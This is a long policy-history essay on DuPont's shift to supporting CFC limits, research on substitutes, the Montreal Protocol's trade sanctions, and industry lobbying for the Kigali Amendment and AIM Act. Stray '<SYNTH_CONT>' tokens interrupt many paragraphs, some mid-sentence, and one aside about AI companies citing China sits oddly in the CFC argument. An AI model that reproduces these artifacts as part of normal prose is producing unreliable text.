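DuPont's research budget helps show whether it expected a large market for substitutes, but the record for the 1970s is unclear. Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the decade. A much lower figure of $3 million to $4 million a year, or $15 million to $20 million over five years, appears in the business ethics literature, which relied on a Harvard Business School case for this period. The larger figure may include work on manufacturing processes or trial plants, but neither figure comes with a breakdown.

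DuPont spent nothing on substitutes in the early 1980s. It resumed spending, at about $5 million, around 1986, then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, which Falkner calls the largest research effort of any producer. By 1993 the company claimed to have invested more than $500 million in its alternatives, apparently including the plants to make them.

How far the 1988 budget exceeded DuPont's spending in the 1970s depends on which estimate of the earlier spending is right. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1977 and 1988. If DuPont spent $70 million over five years, it averaged $14 million a year, or nearly $30 million in 1988 money, and its 1988 budget only returned to that level. If it spent $3 million to $4 million a year, the 1988 budget was at least four times as large in real terms. Either way, DuPont cut its research when the threat of regulation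 faded and raised it sharply after governments signed the treaty. The small 1986 budget also suggests that DuPont had not yet committed to producing the substitutes quickly when it first supported a limit.

### Were substitutes already available?

According to many accounts, governments could agree on the Montreal Protocol because industry already had replacements for CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and the New York Times wrote in 2002 that substitutes had been "readily available." If this is right, the treaty cost its signatories little and mostly formalized what DuPont was going to do anyway.

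The best evidence for this view concerns HFC-134a, the leading replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont identified the compound as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the treaty. Pielke argues that the technology and the rules helped each other along, not that the technology came first and the rules followed. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin's remark that "without regulation there could be no substitutes" but that, in many people's minds, there could also be no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

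Dugoua tested the claim by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve of the 14 came from an industry-backed scientific report of December 1988. She searched the texts for every name each molecule goes by, including 39 other names for HCFC-22, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, with few before 1987 and many afterwards.

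Patents and articles on many chemicals might have increased in those years for unrelated reasons, such as more research money. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a category in American law that includes benzene and formaldehyde. These chemicals have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with the ozone layer. From 171 of them, she chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987. She then measured how much more patents and articles on the substitutes increased than those on this group, a method called difference-in-differences.

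By this measure, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year. For scientific articles the increase was 576%. The difference became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a plausible delay for research that began after September 1987.

The 400% figure is probably too high, because more than a third of the patents mentioned several of the 14 molecules and were counted more than once. Dugoua also treated the 14 as a single subject and compared it with a weighted blend of air pollutants, chosen to match its history before the treaty. The estimated increases were about 135% for patents and 177% for articles, which are still large. Dugoua published the study in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2025.

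Dugoua's monthly patent data give little support to a version of the older story in which companies had done the research before 1987 and kept it secret. Several companies were working on the same molecules and the first to file would win, so they should have rushed to patent any secret research once the treaty made it valuable. Dugoua found a gradual rise in patents with no sudden peak. Most of DuPont's patents date from after 1989. DuPont and Allied-Signal probably did have a head start on some of the technology, because within weeks of the treaty they applied for a few patents that later inventors cited heavily. A head start would also fit Pielke's count of DuPont's applications.

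She also considered whether consumers' fear of the ozone hole had caused the increase. Six of the molecules had only industrial uses that consumers never see, such as cooling large buildings or cleaning precision parts. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply.

Dugoua's results cannot isolate the effect of the 1987 treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel's report, DuPont's announcement and the tighter treaty limits of 1990 and 1992 all fall within the period she measured, and she acknowledges that her estimate includes the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that carried them out. Her evidence is strong that most of the work on substitutes came after 1987, but weaker on how much of it the treaty's original 50% cut would have produced.

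### A known molecule and a product ready for sale

Pielke's and Dugoua's evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because they count different things. Chemists had known of the substitute molecules for decades, and the earliest patents on compounds of this kind date from the 1930s. The best candidates had to resemble CFCs but contain fewer or no chlorine atoms, so the list was short and well known. Replacing one chlorine atom in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine and so cannot destroy ozone the way CFCs do.

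Before a refrigerator maker could use a substitute, someone had to find out whether the compound was poisonous, work out how to make thousands of tonnes of it cheaply, and adapt machines designed for a different compound. A refrigerant also has to work with the oil in the compressor, which may be why lubricant patents, rare before 1987, became important among the substitute patents afterward.

DuPont had picked out HFC-134a as a possible substitute in 1976, but in March 1988 the compound still faced at least five years of health and safety tests. Steed said that it looked good but "there aren't any guarantees." According to the Los Angeles Times, a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had recently proved so toxic to laboratory animals in DuPont's tests that biologists advised giving up on it before the two-year test was over.

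Development then sped up. In 1988 the industry did not expect to produce HFC-134a commercially before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI. Carmakers did not plan to begin installing air conditioners that used HFC-134a until 1994, 18 years after DuPont first identified it.

Other reductions were easy from the start. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production and cooled many American homes. CFCs were so cheap that car mechanics let leftover gas escape whenever they refilled an air conditioner, so recycling could save a lot of gas at little cost. Dugoua concludes that the first cuts were cheap and each further cut would have been more expensive and less certain. The 50% target of 1987 was roughly what industry thought it could manage. Industry could then attempt deeper cuts because the first one had prompted the research.

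In 1986, DuPont knew enough to believe it could develop substitutes, so it accepted a limit. It did not yet have most of the products it later sold. Steed and his colleagues were betting that the research would succeed, with better odds than most of their competitors.

### Who gained and who paid

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Another economist, Mancur Olson, argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, used these ideas to sort environmental rules by who benefits and who bears the costs. In what they call a Stiglerian situation, the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread thinly over many others. The companies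 lobby for the rule, nobody has much reason to fight it, and it tends to last. In an Olsonian situation, the benefits are spread over the public, while a few companies bear the costs and have a strong reason to resist.

Before 1986, limits on CFCs were closer to the Olsonian pattern, at least as the producers saw it, because everyone would benefit a little from a thicker ozone layer and a handful of producers would lose a product. The prospect of expensive substitutes moved the case towards the Stiglerian pattern, since fewer than six major producers stood to gain and millions of people would pay slightly more for refrigerators. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy", in which environmental groups and DuPont wanted some of the same things for different reasons.

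The costs fell most heavily on a few groups. Small producers in developing countries stood to lose their entire market, so they would oppose the treaty unless somebody compensated them. American carmakers also had a lot to lose, because about 140 million cars on American roads would need CFCs to keep their air conditioners working and DuPont planned to stop production in 1994. They successfully lobbied the government to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs in 1995, as Olson would have predicted of organised companies with a concentrated interest.

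A company may also support a rule that raises its own costs because the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $3 to a smaller rival's. If the market price rises by $2, the large company makes $1 more profit per unit and the rival makes $1 less.

European CFC makers suspected something like this in 1986, when they feared that DuPont supported a limit because it had secretly made a breakthrough. Dugoua's month-by-month figures give that suspicion little support, and DuPont was not especially aggressive towards its large competitors. Steed tried to persuade them to support limits too, and thirteen producers, including DuPont, shared the cost of testing the new chemicals for toxicity and environmental effects. The theory fits the small producers better, since the new market shut them out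 whether or not DuPont intended it.

### DuPont's influence over what counted as feasible

Once DuPont and its competitors were developing the substitutes, governments depended on them to know how fast a phase-out could go. Falkner calls the companies' power to direct innovation and its introduction to the market "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes. They invited industry experts to join the UNEP panel that assessed the technology, and in 1989 the panel reported that countries could cut their use of the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

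This influence differed from ordinary lobbying because a producer that told a government a deadline was impossible also decided how much to spend on meeting it. At the treaty parties' 1990 meeting in London, the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, and Hoechst was ready for an early date. DuPont doubted that this was possible, and the American government argued for 2000. The parties chose 2000.

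Falkner uses these events to challenge the idea that rules simply force companies to innovate. Dugoua found that the treaty did force them to innovate, but she also thinks the 1987 targets reflected what industry expected to achieve, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. The treaty gave companies a reason to do the research, which then helped determine how strict the next version could be.

The producers' power was limited because they did not control their customers. DuPont discovered this in the part of its CFC business that had been making the most money.

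### Where DuPont miscalculated

Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. In the late 1980s they argued that they could not do without it, and the American military, the largest buyer of electronics, required its use. The chemical producers warned that CFC-113 would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. DuPont planned to develop a new solvent that customers could use in the same machines.

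Most CFC-113 customers were never going to buy a substitute from DuPont. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a cleaner derived from natural materials. Other companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. An environmental manager at one large electronics firm explained that "we would be better off moving at our own pace." World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

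DuPont had reasoned that customers would pay more for a chemical that made up a small part of their costs. This was true of refrigeration, where manufacturers had worked closely with the chemical companies for years and needed some refrigerant to make their product work. Electronics companies had weaker ties to the chemical industry and were used to changing their processes, so they saw removing the CFC solvent as another manufacturing improvement.

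European spray-can makers also turned away from the chemical companies, which had offered them HCFC-22 as a replacement propellant. Some, including Johnson Wax, began advertising their sprays as "ozone friendly", and the rest of the industry soon followed them to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper to buy, although converting the factories cost more. DuPont had expected spray-can makers to stop using CFCs, so this hurt its plans less than losing electronics customers did.

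Congress also took some of the expected profit. When a limit makes CFCs scarce, their price can rise far above what they cost to make, giving producers a windfall. Environmental groups persuaded Congress to tax it. DuPont said it had held its CFC prices down after the treaty to keep customers who might later buy substitutes, so it may have planned to collect less of the windfall than its critics feared.

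HCFCs caused a longer dispute. The 1987 treaty did not restrict them, and DuPont hoped they would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. But HCFCs still contained chlorine, and by 1988 some scientists were warning that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable. Environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs.

DuPont argued that HCFCs were a necessary bridge. It said that if Congress threatened to restrict them, companies would not invest in making them, customers would keep using CFCs for longer, and more chlorine would reach the stratosphere. The argument had some merit. HCFC-123, which DuPont particularly defended, has less than 2% of the ozone-depleting power of CFC-12. But a company protecting a large investment would make the same argument, and DuPont wanted HCFCs allowed for decades. In 1990 Congress limited HCFCs anyway and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted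 controls on the most damaging ones.

The international talks went better for DuPont. In London in 1990, governments only urged an end to HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen in 1992, they set a binding phase-out for 2020. After lobbying by American companies, they allowed use in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030. In Vienna in 1995, they kept the 2020 date and let companies supply HCFCs for existing equipment for ten more years. A technical panel had advised that 2015 was feasible but would force owners to replace machines that still worked.

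Companies had different interests in these dates. DuPont and the French producer Elf Atochem had expanded HCFC production. ICI had put more of its money into HFCs and told the British government that customers could switch to them early. European governments other than France came to advocate tighter limits on HCFCs, while the United States defended their use. ICI's position is closer to raising rivals' costs than anything DuPont did in 1986, because a faster phase-out would have hurt DuPont's product and helped ICI's.

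Because HFCs warm the climate, Greenpeace promoted refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. In 1992 it arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten of them. German competitors first campaigned against the design and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. In the United States, safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out, and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. The chemical companies kept most of the market for larger commercial refrigeration everywhere, including Germany.

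## Foreign competition as a reason for a treaty

DuPont could have sold substitutes in the United States under an American ban on CFCs, but it wanted an international limit because an American law would have left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. Producers had made this point ever since the 1978 ban on CFC sprays, and until 1986 they used it to oppose any new rules. It became an argument for a treaty only when a lawsuit made American regulation likely.

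### What the 1978 ban cost American producers

Three federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in sprays in March 1978, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), but a spray could still contain them as a solvent or an active ingredient. In 1979 the European Community adopted only a voluntary agreement to limit CFC production, according to the chronology *Ozone and CFC's*, and ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for use in sprays.

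Maxwell and Briscoe put the American loss at an estimated 20% of the world market. They don't explain how they calculated this, but other figures suggest that the estimate is about right. DuPont's shares of American and world capacity in the mid-1970s imply that American plants had a little under half of the world total. By March 1987 about 70% of production was outside the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. The American share had therefore fallen by somewhat less than 20 percentage points. The comparison is rough because it sets capacity against output and because foreign demand was growing anyway.

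The American share of world production can fall without any production moving abroad. Suppose American plants make 45 of every 100 tonnes sold in the world, and 20 of those 45 go into American spray cans. If a ban ends that use and nothing else changes, American plants make 25 of the remaining 80 tonnes. Their share drops from 45% to 31%, although foreign plants make as much as before. Most of the actual fall in the American share probably happened this way, because CFCs were expensive to ship and producers sold them mainly near their plants.

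Government officials nevertheless cited the ban as proof that acting alone was useless. Commerce Department staff wrote in a list of questions for a White House meeting on 18 March 1987 that unilateral action in the 1970s "did not produce a reduction in CFC emissions" (Reagan Library, *Stratospheric Ozone V*, 2024). World production had recovered by 1987, but the growth came from refrigeration, air conditioning and foam, and would have happened without the ban. Emissions would have been higher still if Americans had also kept using CFC sprays.

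Companies that used CFCs had a better case about foreign competition than those that made them. If American law had forced refrigerator makers to give up CFCs, a foreign manufacturer could have kept using them and shipped its refrigerators to the United States. But refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's price, so the foreign manufacturer would not have saved much.

### One premise and two conclusions

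When the EPA proposed in 1980 to go beyond sprays, the Alliance disputed the science and DuPont asked for any new controls to be international. DuPont's request rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A rule that applies only in the United States restricts American producers and leaves foreign ones free.
2. Foreign producers will then supply customers that American producers cannot, or will sell CFCs to foreign factories that compete with American ones.
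3. World emissions will fall by little or nothing, while American companies lose sales and workers lose jobs.
4. The United States should therefore not act alone.

American AI companies now reach step 4 by citing China, but that step does not settle whether anyone should act. One could conclude that the United States should have no rule, which requires assuming that other countries will not agree to limits or that the harm is not worth preventing. One could also conclude that all the producing countries should have the same rule, which requires assuming that they can be brought to agree.

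Between 1980 and 1985 DuPont stated the second conclusion, but in practice it got the first. UNEP's talks on an ozone convention took four years, and the resulting Vienna Convention did not limit CFCs. DuPont lost nothing by asking for an international rule, because it had little reason to expect one. It also stopped researching substitutes, which suggests it did not think a worldwide limit was coming.

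The Reagan administration was still divided over the two conclusions in March 1987. The Commerce Department's staff saw "little prospect of inducing countries to join a protocol", given that so few had followed the American ban on sprays. They also noted that 28 countries had signed the 1985 convention but only six to eight had ratified it. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, and Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators, also opposed acting alone, but they told a House subcommittee that month that they expected a treaty, possibly by September. Thomas warned that if the United States restricted its own industry first, other countries would feel less pressure to agree to a global limit.

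When DuPont testified to Congress against unilateral regulation in 1987, it could have wanted either no rule yet or a rule that applied to everyone. The second reading is more plausible than it would have been in 1980, because by the time it testified, DuPont had publicly supported an international limit for months.

### The lawsuit against the EPA

The Clean Air Act required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that, in his judgement, could reasonably be expected to affect the ozone layer and so endanger public health. In its 1980 proposal, the EPA called continued CFC emissions a significant and growing threat and described large reductions as the only acceptable long-term strategy, but it then issued no rule. The NRDC sued in November 1984, arguing that the agency had already made the judgement that obliged it to act.

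Two State Department lawyers followed the case because it was relevant to the treaty talks. Colson and Kennedy (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, describe how the Alliance asked to join the suit as a defendant so that it could take part in any settlement. The court admitted it in March 1985. That December the EPA and the NRDC agreed on terms, which a judge approved in May 1986. The terms required the EPA to propose rules, or justify having none, by 1 May 1987 and to make a final decision by 1 November 1987. The Alliance neither supported nor opposed the timetable. Kennedy guessed that it did not want to concede that the EPA would have enough time to reach a reasoned decision.

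The settlement required the EPA to decide whether to regulate, but did not require it to regulate. David Doniger of the NRDC has since said the agency was legally obliged to act, but that was the NRDC's claim, and the court never ruled on it because the parties settled.

Doing nothing was nevertheless becoming less viable. If the EPA refused to regulate, the NRDC could challenge the decision in the federal appeals court. Judges would overturn it only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency had ignored relevant factors or could not connect its choice to the facts. That standard favoured the agency, but Colson advised Ambassador John Negroponte in June 1987 that a decision to take no action "would not be sustained." He gave this as the lawyers' best judgement, which his superiors had not reviewed. The EPA would have had to argue against the official record, which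 by then included statements that the ozone layer faced a large risk if people went on using CFCs at existing levels.

In 1980 the producers could hope for no rule at all. By 1986 they were likely to face either an American rule or an international one, and by their own argument the American rule was the worst outcome. Anyone who believed steps 1 to 3 now had to prefer a treaty. The ozone hole had done at least as much as the lawsuit to convince DuPont and the Alliance that American rules were coming.

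NRDC has an interest in crediting its own lawsuit, and Doniger calls the settlement "important leverage both here and abroad." The State Department memos are better evidence, because the lawyers wrote them as confidential advice and had no reason to give NRDC undue credit. In July 1986, Kennedy called the connection between the suit and the treaty talks "obvious." She advised that the two could run separately or together, but at some point it would make sense for them to converge.

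The EPA avoided finishing its own rules before a treaty was in place. The court agreed to move the two deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988, which left time for governments to sign a treaty in September 1987. The agency made the rules it proposed that December depend on ratification, so the limits would not take effect if the treaty was delayed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Thomas repeated that other countries might see no need to join if the United States imposed the limits on its own.

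Doniger concludes that domestic action can support a call for global action, while Thomas thought it would undermine one. They were talking about pressure on different companies. The prospect of an American rule put pressure on American companies, the only ones it would have hurt. A rule already in force would have let European companies sell CFCs without competition from DuPont and given them no new reason to accept limits. The prospect of a rule was therefore more useful than the rule itself, as long as American companies believed it was coming.

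### Few producers and countable output

Companies can ask for a worldwide rule in good faith only if such a rule can work, and one could work for CFCs, which had only a handful of major producers. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the environmental diplomacy scholar Adil Najam argues that once DuPont changed its position, the rest of the industry could follow. Matthew Paterson, also interviewed in the article, adds that UNEP kept the talks out of the UN General Assembly because 20 people can agree more easily than 200.

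CFC output was also easy to count. DuPont had helped make the trade association's production figures reliable, and without such figures governments could hardly have set limits as percentages of 1986 levels. A company deciding whether to accept a cap also wants to know that its rivals will have to keep to theirs.

DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that European producers could not gain an advantage from any of the treaty's provisions. Maxwell and Briscoe do not list the provisions that worried the company, but some of the dangers are easy to infer.

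Suppose a country makes and uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, and a treaty caps only its production, at 50. Its customers can import the other 50 from a country that has not joined. The domestic producer loses half its sales to a foreign one, and the atmosphere receives as much as before. If the treaty caps only consumption, the domestic producer can still make 100 tonnes and export half to countries outside the treaty. The Protocol capped both production and consumption, which closed both routes. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) gives this as one reason the treaty worked, since it reduced leakage, the shift of output to countries without limits.

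The 1986 baseline was less favourable to American companies. They had stopped using CFCs in spray cans in 1978, so their next cuts had to come from refrigeration, foam and solvents. A European country could still meet much of its target by ending that use. This difference may have made the assurance harder to give, although European producers would still have lost a large market.

The administration raised a related worry days before the signing. The draft treaty would have taken effect once countries with about 60% of world CFC production had ratified it. *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort* (1987), a Los Angeles Times editorial, reports that the United States suddenly made a new demand about this threshold. A high threshold protects a country's companies from being bound while a large rival stays out, but it also lets a few reluctant countries block the treaty for everyone. According to the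 editorial, the demand could wreck the agreement. American officials could still have used foreign competition to prevent a treaty, even though it had become a reason for one.

### The European producers

European producers suspected DuPont of a secret breakthrough on substitutes, but the Commerce Department's staff thought the EPA might be overstating how soon a replacement would exist. They complained in March 1987 that the agency's plans seemed to depend on HFC-134a, a "mysterious substance" from an unnamed source.

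Early in 1987 the European industry reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for growth. Chlorine would have built up in the atmosphere even faster under this proposal than under DuPont's freeze.

Governments met in Vienna that February and made little progress. In a New York Times report of 28 February, also in the Reagan Library file, Benedick accused some participants of "concentrating more on short-term profits than on our common responsibility" to the environment. He blamed a few countries and some representatives of European chemical companies for wanting to prolong the talks. Benedick was a negotiator trying to embarrass the other side, but the two sides did disagree about the size of the cuts. The conference chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, expected a freeze and then a 20% cut, which Benedick called "simply ridiculous."

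The European Community was the second-largest producer of CFCs and the leading exporter. Under its rules, it could not negotiate officially until its members agreed on a common position, which they had not yet done. West Germany was close to the American position and prepared to seek a 50% cut, while Britain, where ICI was based, was at the other extreme.

They changed their position within months. A 1987 State Department memo, written before the final conference in September, reported that a treaty largely on American terms was within reach and that many countries now supported a freeze followed by significant reductions. The memo mainly credited the department, the government's overseas information agency and Thomas. The 50% cut that governments signed in Montreal was well short of what the Americans had first proposed, and was the same figure West Germany had been ready to seek in February.

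Maxwell and Briscoe hold that DuPont and the European producers had the same long-term interest in a market for substitutes. If so, that interest cannot explain why DuPont moved months earlier. The European companies had lost nothing to the American spray-can ban, do not seem to have faced anything like the NRDC's lawsuit, and could still hope to avoid regulation entirely. This is some evidence that the legal threat led DuPont to move earlier, although the companies also differed in their confidence about substitutes and in what they knew of one another's research.

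### Why staying outside the treaty was costly

A treaty among the main producers would have failed if other countries had built CFC plants and supplied everyone else. The parties dealt with this in Article 4, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. Under the original 1987 text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, every member had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Within three years, members had to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those from non-members. Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also ban imports from non-members of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

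Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members, and could not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-members make the chemicals. Equipment for recycling CFCs or producing substitutes was exempt. A non-member that could show it was meeting the limits anyway could keep its trade, so the penalty was for using CFCs freely and not just for refusing to sign.

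The cost of staying outside the treaty grew with every country that joined. As an invented example, suppose joining costs a country 10 units a year because it has to buy more expensive chemicals, and each member that closes its market costs an outsider 1 unit a year in lost trade. With five members, staying out costs 5 units and is cheaper than joining. Once there are more than 10 members, joining is cheaper, so each remaining outsider has a reason to join whatever it thinks about ozone. Barrett described this pattern in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000). Countries are tempted to leave the cost of protecting the ozone layer to others, but when members impose trade sanctions, each country prefers to join if enough others do.

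The threat of a trade ban only works if outsiders believe it. Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, since their consumers lose cheap imports, so a government that threatens sanctions may not impose them. Barrett argues that the CFC threat was believable because of leakage. If members had kept buying from outsiders, production would have moved to the countries without limits and undone the members' cuts, so banning the imports was in the members' interest. American companies had used the same premise, that production would move abroad, to argue against a domestic rule.

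The ban on CFC imports from non-members began on 1 January 1990, according to the current text of UNEP's *Article 4*. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions. Both can be true if he means that the countries with significant trade to lose had joined, or were about to, by the time the bans applied. He reports one later case in which Russia threatened not to comply with the treaty. The other parties signalled that they would restrict its trade, and this was enough.

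The Commerce Department's staff had doubted any of this would work. They wrote in March 1987 that finding CFC-bearing components from non-member countries inside products assembled elsewhere "borders on the impossible." They were partly right, since experts later advised that a ban on products made with CFCs was impracticable, and the parties never adopted one. The parties also took a legal risk, because the sanctions treated countries differently depending on whether they had signed, and international trade rules generally forbid this. By 2000 no country had complained to the World Trade Organization.

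Article 4 also suited the established producers. Najam points out that American and European companies were worried about new CFC makers in Mexico, India, China and South Africa. The shift to substitutes already put these newcomers at a disadvantage, and Article 4's restrictions on technology and subsidies made it harder to set up a CFC plant in a country outside the treaty.

The trade restrictions' contribution is difficult to measure, because the record would look the same whether the threat of them persuaded countries to join or the countries would have joined anyway. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) concludes that the restrictions contributed significantly to attracting signatories, according to its publisher, Routledge. Frank Biermann, a scholar of environmental governance whom GESDA also interviewed, thinks it is still unclear whether countries joined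 because of the restrictions or because of the money on offer.

The threat of sanctions was apparently not enough for developing countries. Article 4 had been in the treaty since 1987, but their governments still argued that their countries had not caused the problem, since industrial countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. They agreed to the phase-out in London in 1990 only after richer countries promised a fund to pay their costs. Barrett regards the fund as one reason the sanctions could be considered fair. By July 2007 richer countries had paid $2.27 billion into it.

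## China as a reason for limits: HFC producers and the Kigali Amendment

By the 2000s American chemical companies were selling HFCs in place of CFCs, and they again supported limits on a product they made. They held patents on its replacement, and the foreign competitor that worried Congress was now China. Supporters of the limits argued that they would hurt Chinese producers and help American ones. Opponents argued that the limits would favor China.

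### How HFCs came under the ozone treaty

HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat in the atmosphere. R-404A, a refrigerant that DuPont developed, traps 3,922 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA* (2018). In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the Montreal Protocol to phase HFCs down. More than 170 countries agreed to do so in October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019 and reach a cut of about 85% by 2036. Developing countries could start later and finish in the 2040s. Scientists expected the cuts to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

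American industry had wanted this since the mid-2000s. Yurek (2022), in *Hearing on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, explained why on behalf of the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), the equipment makers' trade association. HFCs already fell under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and Congress was considering bills to make companies buy permits for their greenhouse gas emissions. Yurek said these bills would have cost his members far more than their share. As in 1986, the industry preferred the kind of regulation it knew.

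The leading replacements were hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly in the air. HFO-1234yf, now common in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1/350 as much as the HFC-134a it replaces. The main American patent holders, Chemours and Honeywell, were the successors of the two largest American CFC makers. DuPont spun off Chemours in 2015, and Allied-Signal took the name Honeywell after a merger in 1999.

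Yurek told the Senate that "the clock is running" on the patents, and that foreign competitors would be much keener on a worldwide phase-down once the patents had expired. The American companies would gain more from an early limit, because it would create customers while they could still charge a premium, before other chemical makers could sell the same products.

### The jobs estimate and who paid for it

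Supporters took most of their economic figures from one study, Inforum and JMS Consulting's *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018). AHRI and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, a lobby that DuPont had helped to found under another name in 1980, commissioned it. Inforum is an economic forecasting group at the University of Maryland. JMS Consulting belonged to Joseph M. Steed, who had recommended in 1986 that DuPont support a limit on CFCs.

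The study estimated that ratification would add 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027 and improve the trade balance by $12.5 billion a year. Including jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where these workers spend their wages, the estimated total was 150,000.

Nearly all of the gain depended on what the researchers assumed about market shares for air conditioners, refrigerators and related equipment:

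| | 2016 | 2027, no ratification | 2027, ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports' share of American demand | 35.5% | 45.2% | 36.7% |
| Imports | $18.5 billion | $34.5 billion | $27.9 billion |
| American share of world exports | 7.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Exports | $6.8 billion | $11.0 billion | $16.0 billion |

Ratification therefore cut imports by about $6.5 billion and raised exports by $5 billion. Another $1 billion came from trade in the refrigerants themselves.

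The researchers based the shares on interviews with economists at the producing companies and on a questionnaire for industry experts. The questionnaire asked whether ratification would make the United States more competitive and, if so, by how much the trade balance would improve. The choices were $5 billion, $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, so an expert who expected a gain of $1 billion could not give that answer. The companies knew their markets and may have been right, but they wanted the treaty, and the model mostly converted their expectations into job estimates.

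Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that campaigns for free markets, rejected the estimate. In *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Lieberman (2018) argued that any hiring by the winning companies would come at their competitors' expense, so employment in the sector would hardly change. He also argued that restaurants, supermarkets and hotels would pay more for cooling and employ fewer people. The study's results cannot test this second point, because it assumed that Americans would spend the same $76.2 billion on equipment in 2027 with or without the treaty and did not model how higher costs would affect other businesses.

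### The AIM Act

President Trump did not send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate in his first term, although the industry asked him to. In June 2018 the Alliance, whose members included Chemours, Honeywell and the Japanese company Daikin, wrote to him that ratification would give American industry a head start in the world market. A group of Republican senators also wrote to him that month. According to the trade news site Cooling Post, they warned that without ratification the United States could lose its advantage to China and other countries, which they accused of "dumping outdated products" on the American and world markets.

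One of the signatories, John Kennedy of Louisiana, introduced a bill to cut HFCs domestically in 2019 with Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware. Both had local reasons to be interested, since Chemours has its headquarters in Delaware and Yurek listed Louisiana first among the states that produce HFC substitutes. Sixteen Democrats and sixteen Republicans co-sponsored the bill. Congress passed it in December 2020 as the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, part of a large spending bill that Trump signed. The act requires the EPA to cut production and consumption of HFCs to about 15% of their 2011–2013 average by 2036.

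By the spring of 2021, 16 states had proposed their own limits on HFCs and six had finished their rules, according to Courthouse News' *US Embarks on 85% Slash of Ubiquitous Super-Pollutant* (2021). A national schedule was easier to plan for, especially for equipment makers that need five to ten years to design a new product line. However, the House version of the bill did not override state rules, and Lieberman complained about this when he testified against the bill in January 2020.

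Lieberman's main objection was price. His *Promoting American Innovation And Jobs* (2020) reported that online suppliers sold HFC-134a for $5 to $7 a pound and HFO-1234yf for about $50. He asked why the new refrigerants could not simply compete with the old ones for buyers. In another article, *Climate Rent-Seeking Backfiring on Chemours*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute accused Chemours and Honeywell of "rent seeking", meaning using politics to obtain income that a company could not earn by serving customers better.

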